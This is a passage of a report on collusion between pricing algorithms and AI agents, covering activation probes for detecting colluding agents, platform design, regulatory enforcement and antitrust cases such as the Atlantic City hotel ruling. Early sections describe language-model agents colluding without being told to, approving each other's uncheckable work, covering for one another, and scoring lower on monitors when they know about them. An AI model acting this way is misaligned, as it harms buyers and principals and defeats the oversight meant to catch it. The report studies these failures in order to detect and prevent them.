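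### When nobody tells the agents to collude

The colluders in NARCBench have different instructions from the honest agents. A probe trained on both groups may partly detect the instruction to collude, which would be of little use for finding collusion that arises without instructions.

Rose and colleagues therefore applied their probes to an experiment designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a faulty character limit kept them from sending enough information for the work to be checked properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way the researchers counted as collusive. The agents openly expressed an intention to collude in only two of those rounds.

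| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier on all agents' activations | 0.73 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.64 |
| Difference between high and low scores | 0.51 |
| Several features of the scores | 0.50 |
| Highest score | 0.49 |

The three methods based only on the agents' scores did no better than guessing. The probes may have failed to detect collusion when agents weren't instructed to collude, but there may also have been less collusion than the labels indicate. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have shown poor judgement, rather than colluded, when they approved work they couldn't check.

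Collusion can also be harder to detect when agents know about the monitoring. According to Rose and colleagues, a later study by Das and colleagues found that the probes still ranked colluding agents above honest ones fairly well, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. This could happen if awareness lowered every agent's score. For example, a threshold of 1.0 separates a colluder at 1.5 from an honest agent at 0.5. If both scores fall by 0.6, the colluder still ranks higher but no longer triggers the alarm. An operator could recalibrate the threshold with agents that know about the monitoring if it had reliable examples of both honest and collusive behaviour.

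### Who could use these methods

Buyers can't inspect the agents of the sellers that overcharge them, and the sellers have little reason to help. A competition authority could inspect the agents on the buyers' behalf. The regret audit suits this purpose best, because it works with any pricing software and needs no evidence of intent. An agent's written reasoning may support a case, but a firm that expected an inspection could tell its agent to write less. To examine activations, the authority would need cooperation from whoever runs the model.

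A principal that suspects its own agent of favouring a rival already has the agent's sales records and can usually read its reasoning. The agent's regret measures how much the principal would gain from a different price if rivals didn't react. If regret is high, the principal could try that price for a while. If rivals retaliate and its profit falls, the agent may have been right not to charge it. If they don't, the principal has found a costly mistake, though not necessarily disloyalty. The collusion probes are poorly suited to this case because Rose and colleagues trained them on committees rather than sellers.

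A principal whose own agents may be covering for each other can read all their messages. If it runs models with open weights, it can also compare all the agents' activations, which competing firms could do only by sharing access. It can use regret only where it knows the value of each possible choice. *Colosseum* uses simulated workplaces where these values are known, but a company rarely knows them for a code review. Probes are therefore more useful to this principal than to buyers or to a firm with a single agent. However, they were least reliable in the test most similar to this principal's problem, where two agents approved each other's work without instructions to collude.

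## Preventing collusion through market design and law

Tests for collusion miss many cases and flag innocent ones. Platforms and regulators can instead change the market so that collusion is no longer profitable, though most such changes give buyers less choice or make sellers less efficient.

### Rewarding price cuts with visibility

An online marketplace can reward low prices by choosing which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, study two rules for doing this. The simpler rule is to show customers only the cheapest products. The table applies that rule to the two-seller logit market, with one product on display. A buyer's benefit is the average value of being able to shop there, in the same units as the price.

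| | Price | Benefit per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete, both on display | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Sellers compete, cheaper one on display | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sellers collude, both on display | 1.93 | 0.33 |
| Sellers collude, one on display | 1.80 | 0.29 |

Competing sellers undercut each other for the platform's single place until the price reaches cost, and buyers gain even though they have half as many products to choose from. If the sellers collude, they all charge the same price and let the platform pick one of them at random. The price then falls by only 6%, which is too little to make up for the product buyers lose.

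The other rule lets a seller keep the place it has won unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin, such as 0.30. Suppose two sellers plan to share the place at 1.80, which would earn each an average of 0.276 per round. One of them charges 1.79 instead and wins the place. It can then lower its price to 1.30 and keep the place, because the rival would have to charge less than 1.00, its cost, to displace it. At 1.30 the cheater earns 0.283 per round, slightly more than it would earn by colluding. The rival can't punish it without selling at a loss, so cheating is more profitable no matter how patient the sellers are.

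The working-paper version of Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) tested both rules on Q-learning sellers in this market. The simple rule lowered prices by 7% but left buyers about 7% worse off. At its best setting, the rule with a protected place lowered prices by 18% and left buyers 25% better off, or 50% better off with software that also tracked who held the place. The results depended on how the sellers learned. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the protected place helped buyers in 68% of cases and the simple rule in 13%. When the products were closer substitutes, so that buyers lost little by seeing only one, the simple rule helped buyers in 83% of cases.

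Protecting a seller's place also shields it from better competitors, because a new seller with slightly lower costs can't win the place unless it can undercut by the full margin. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, also object to leaving buyers with a single seller. They propose hiding only sellers that charge more than a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1.05, both sellers would charge 1.05 and stay on display, and the benefit per buyer would rise to 1.13. But if the cost of a unit rose to 1.10, both would rather stay hidden than sell at a loss, and buyers would get nothing. Brero and colleagues therefore trained the platform's rule with reinforcement learning. The trained rules outperformed the hand-designed ones and kept working when costs changed. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) applies the same approach to a platform that doesn't know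 its sellers' costs.

The platform also has to want lower prices. Many marketplaces take a percentage of sales, and neither of Johnson and colleagues' rules raised revenue per customer in their simulations. With 70% of customers seeing only the featured seller, the protected place would have paid for itself only if each 1% gain to buyers had attracted about 2% more shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that a recommendation system designed to maximise the platform's profit strengthens collusion between pricing algorithms. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes platforms and sellers that separately learn to profit from biases in customers' AI shopping agents, and together harm consumers more than either could alone.

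### Hiding rivals' prices

Sellers can't respond to price cuts they don't see, and in experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one agent could no longer see its rival's prices. Idowu and colleagues suggest milder restrictions, such as showing agents only averages, delaying the data, or letting agents trade under changing pseudonyms. Regulators already place similar limits on human firms. When container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements, the European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding intentions.

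Posted prices are much harder to hide. A seller's agent can visit a rival's shop as a customer, so a platform could hide prices from sellers only by hiding them from buyers too, who could then no longer compare them. Delaying the data does little to prevent collusion among patient sellers. Hiding prices can also slow honest competition, since the standard learning algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested became competitive far sooner when they used their rival's price.

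Limits on information therefore suit auctions and private contracts better than shops. A government could announce who won a tender without publishing the losing bids, which would make it harder for a cartel to check that its members had bid as agreed. But outsiders would also find it harder to spot a corrupt official.

A platform can also withhold its own data from sellers. Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that knows more about demand than its sellers do and recommends prices to them. When the sellers used pricing algorithms, the recommendations reduced buyers' benefit by 31% on average. Buyers could still compare prices without the recommendations, but sellers would respond less accurately to changes in demand.

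### Limiting a shared provider

The table shows what would happen in the four-seller market if a shared provider maximised its clients' joint profit and the other sellers priced independently.

| Sellers that share a provider | Clients' price | Other sellers' price |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.33 |
| Two | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Three | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| All four | 2.05 | – |
| Two pairs, each with its own provider | 1.49 | – |

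The damage grows faster than the provider's share, which is an argument for a cap. A cap of 50% would rule out the third and fourth rows, but two providers could still split the market and raise the price by 12%. Eschenbaum saw no effect among Australian batteries below a share of about 30%, which would support a lower cap. But his figure comes from one market and refers to the share of capacity offered near the market price. That share changes from one auction to the next, so a battery owner couldn't know when signing a contract whether the contract would take the provider over the limit. A cap would also force some firms to use worse software if the largest provider had grown by being the best.

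Xu and colleagues recommend that competition authorities count independent decision-makers rather than firms when they measure market concentration. The usual measure adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so ten landlords with 10% each give a total of 1,000. If six of them let one provider set their rents jointly, they would count as one landlord with 60%, and the total would rise to 4,000. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

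This count depends on what the software maximises. If it serves each landlord separately, the right count is still 1,000. Two shops that rent the same language model shouldn't automatically count as one, since Xu and colleagues found that bids from such copies are barely correlated. An authority would have to find out who chooses the software's objective and whose data it uses, which providers rarely publish.

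Adding a competitor can work better than restricting the existing ones. Idowu and colleagues cite French mobile telephony, where three operators had avoided offering cheap plans. After a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched low-cost brands.

### Leniency for the first to report

Cartel members have a reason to betray each other if the first to confess escapes punishment. MAN revealed the European truck cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the other manufacturers €2.93 billion in total.

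Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's (2023) version for pricing algorithms. A regulator guarantees the income of the first seller that cuts its price from a collusive level, but pays only if the others retaliate. In the four-seller market, a seller that cuts its price under a grim trigger earns 0.355 in that round and about 0.08 in each later round. If the regulator tops up the later profits to the collusive level of 0.20, the seller loses nothing by cheating. Collusion then fails at any discount factor, and the regulator never has to pay because nobody colludes.

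However, the regulator must first recognise a collusive price and tell retaliation from ordinary competition. Sellers could also stage a price cut and a price war to collect the payments. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to earn rewards.

Confessions are also hard to rely on. If a program has only learned that high prices are profitable, there is no conspiracy to disclose, and a language model's account of its own motives may be false. Its owner could still hand over messages in which the agents agreed on prices. Without such messages, the owner would have little reason to come forward, because tacit collusion is usually legal and there would be no fine to avoid.

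### A written prohibition and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* compares telling agents not to collude with making collusion costly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a version of Lin and colleagues' two-product market, in which each firm can make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against each other, which gave six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition:

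- With no governance, the prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt also banned coordinating production, dividing up products and restricting output to raise prices.
- With external enforcement, a program watched the firms' output and imposed penalties according to a published schedule. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of 200. As a last resort, the program suspended it from the market. Before every decision, the agents read their current status and how to improve it.

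The researchers compared each run with competition and scored it from 0 to 4 on how much more the firms specialised and how much more one firm dominated the market for a good.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | External enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs scored 4 (severe) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Leading firm's share of a good (64% under competition) | about 89% | about 86% | about 76% |
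| Firms' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The shares in the fourth row follow from the average concentration the researchers report. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. The prohibition had little effect overall, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first penalty took effect around round five.

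The result is less clear about harm to buyers. The program penalised specialisation and concentration and sent agents notices to diversify, and the researchers then judged its success by the same two measures. Because no condition had the notices without the fines, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the fines and how much from the more specific instructions.

The profits also make it unclear whether buyers were overcharged. Two competing firms in this market would together earn about 2,889 per round, so they would take about 28 rounds to earn the ungoverned firms' 79,829. If these runs lasted 50 rounds, as Lin and colleagues' did, the ungoverned firms divided up the goods but earned only a little over half of what competing firms would have earned. The paper's measure of excess profit doesn't settle the question, because it compares a whole run with a single competitive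 round. Fines also account for part of the drop in profit under enforcement.

### What an enforcer has to know

The program needed each firm's output of each good in every round, its profit to calculate fines, and a stable identity to attach the fines to. It did not need access to the agents' reasoning, or a language model to judge them. The designers set the thresholds using the competitive and monopoly outcomes, which they could calculate because they had chosen the demand and the costs.

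A penalty deters a firm if the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In this market, a firm earns 1,800 per round if the two firms divide the goods completely and 1,444 if they compete, so the gain is 356. The lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630, which is enough if the program always detects collusion. If the program detects collusion only half the time, the expected fine is 315, which is less than the gain, so deterrence would require the 75% fine.

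Few real markets could supply all this information. Electricity markets come closest, because the market operator sees every bid and knows who sold what. But it doesn't know what stored energy is worth to a battery's owner. The operator of an online marketplace knows sellers' prices and sales there and can suspend them, but it doesn't know their costs or what they sell elsewhere. Nobody has even the sales data for all the shops in a town.

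Without knowing firms' costs, an enforcer could punish efficient specialisation. In this experiment, each unit the enforcer shifted to the higher-cost firm would cost 10 more to produce.

A simpler penalty can be based on prices alone. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, which Idowu and colleagues describe, collusion between Q-learning platforms almost disappeared when the researchers penalised any platform that charged more than the market average. Among Lee's language models, however, such a penalty would fall on price leaders like Gemini, even though they earned less than the rivals that followed with slightly lower prices. Idowu and colleagues call this the attribution problem. The harm comes from how the agents interact, so it is hard to say which of them to penalise. A developer could also make a small change to a penalised agent and present it as a new one.

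### Controls inside one organisation

A company that runs all its agents has much of the access and control that an outside enforcer lacks. It can log every message, action and change to shared memory, replay an episode with the agents' private channel removed, and switch agents off. Idowu and colleagues recommend combining constant monitoring with random audits, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect to be checked. They also recommend separating roles. For example, the team that tunes agents for performance shouldn't control the thresholds for collusion alarms, and agents that monitor others shouldn't share in the reward for finished work.

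Separating the reward removes one reason for the monitor to approve bad work, but it doesn't give the monitor a reason to report it. The supervisors in Tirole's model needed such a reason. Rewarding every report could encourage false ones, so someone has to check them.

Companies can also restrict what agents say to each other or regularly change their partners and underlying models. Changing partners prevents agents from returning favours, but new partners have to learn how to work together. Agents with fewer ways to communicate may duplicate work or miss information that only one of them has. Idowu and colleagues add that agents could still signal through the timing or order of their actions, and that a company may not know what normal behaviour looks like in a new kind of task. A company should therefore also test its controls on honest agents to find out how much useful cooperation the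 controls prevent.

### Why American law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so high prices alone don't violate it. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that plaintiffs must show something like a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

Courts accept circumstantial evidence of collusion, but similar behaviour isn't enough, because firms can arrive at it independently. Plaintiffs must also show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a competing firm, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two may show only that the sellers watch each other.

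### The Atlantic City hotels

The case concerns six casino-hotels in Atlantic City that used Rainmaker, pricing software now owned by Cendyn. According to the guests who sued, each hotel continuously supplied private data on its prices and occupancy. The software combined the data and recommended room rates to all six hotels, which accepted them 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override a rate.

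A lower court dismissed the case. It found no plausible claim that the software pooled the data, and it noted that the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed. It gave more weight to the fact that all the hotels used the software at the same time than to when each had signed up. It also held that guests can't be expected to explain how secret software works before they can obtain evidence from its owner.

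The other main argument was about the hotels' pricing. Between 2017 and 2019, their combined occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. Casino-hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble. The court could think of no explanation other than collusion for keeping rates high while rooms stood empty. Economists might point out that an owner may hold a room or flat back for a customer who will pay more. Also, one of the six hotels, Hard Rock, showed no clear trend in its rates, and its occupancy mostly rose.

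These points will matter later in the case, but for now the court assumed that the guests' claims were true and decided only that the case could continue. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it is the first federal appeals court to let such a claim proceed. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels and the same supplier, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) see a potential conflict between the two rulings. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among the hotels by the time they appealed.

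Holland & Knight (2026) describe an emerging consensus that collusion claims over pricing software can survive if competitors pooled confidential data that the software used to recommend prices, and fail if they didn't. The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who reasoned that if a man called Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either.

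The comparison works well for a shared provider, but not for two shops whose separate agents read each other's public prices, because those shops have no common intermediary. If the agents agreed on minimum prices by message, as some have in experiments, a court would have to decide whether that counts as an agreement between their owners, a question the hotel case doesn't answer.

### The RealPage settlement, California and Europe

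The US Justice Department sued RealPage over its rent-setting software in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old, and the company must remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. The settlement binds only RealPage, and landlords can still use rents that rivals advertise publicly.

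California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any common pricing algorithm, which it defines as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier to bring cases under California's antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. They must still show an agreement unless there was coercion.

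European Union law bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without a formal agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had taken part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message and didn't object. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, firms are responsible for the pricing algorithms they use. A firm may still adapt independently to its rivals' prices.

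| Rule | Competitors with a shared provider | Independent agents that collude tacitly |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, after the hotel ruling | Covered if they knowingly pool private data and follow the resulting prices | Not covered |
| RealPage settlement | Covers RealPage only | Not covered |
| California's AB 325 | Covered if there is an agreement or coercion | Not covered |
| EU competition law | Covered if they knowingly take part | Not covered |

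### Whether the law should go further

Existing law may be enough to prevent collusion through shared providers. The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief* in the hotel case urged the court to apply the same rules whether competitors collude directly or through software. The American Antitrust Institute also asked the court to revive the claim. The International Center for Law & Economics warned against treating the use of a common tool as a conspiracy, and asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same spreadsheet formulas. The Third Circuit took this warning seriously but distinguished the spreadsheet example because a spreadsheet doesn't collect rivals' confidential information and turn it into prices.

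The argument for wider liability is strongest for independent agents, because buyers lose just as much when no agreement exists and such agents may leave no messages for a court to read. The Third Circuit did not dispute researchers' doubts that present antitrust law can deal with every future technology. Software, unlike a manager, can follow an order to ignore how rivals will react, so a legislature could require pricing algorithms to keep their calibrated regret low and use Hartline's audit to check that they do.

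Such a rule would have the same problems as the audit with data, unknown costs and firms that merely price badly. Fear of breaking the law might also lead firms to give up useful software, including the ordinary repricers that lowered prices in Musolff's data. There is still little evidence that independent programs raise prices in real markets.

Present evidence supports enforcing the law against shared providers much more strongly than it supports making every high price illegal. For independent agents, a modest step would be to require firms to keep records of their agents' prompts, messages and prices. These records would cost little to keep and would preserve evidence of any explicit agreement, along with the data for a later audit.

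None of these laws is designed for a principal whose own agent works against it. A battery owner whose bidding software gives up profit to help another client might even be among the accused. The owner's best protection is probably its contract with the provider, which could require the software to maximise that owner's profit alone and the provider to share enough data for the owner to check. If every client had such a contract and could enforce it, the provider could no longer coordinate them, and electricity buyers would benefit as well.
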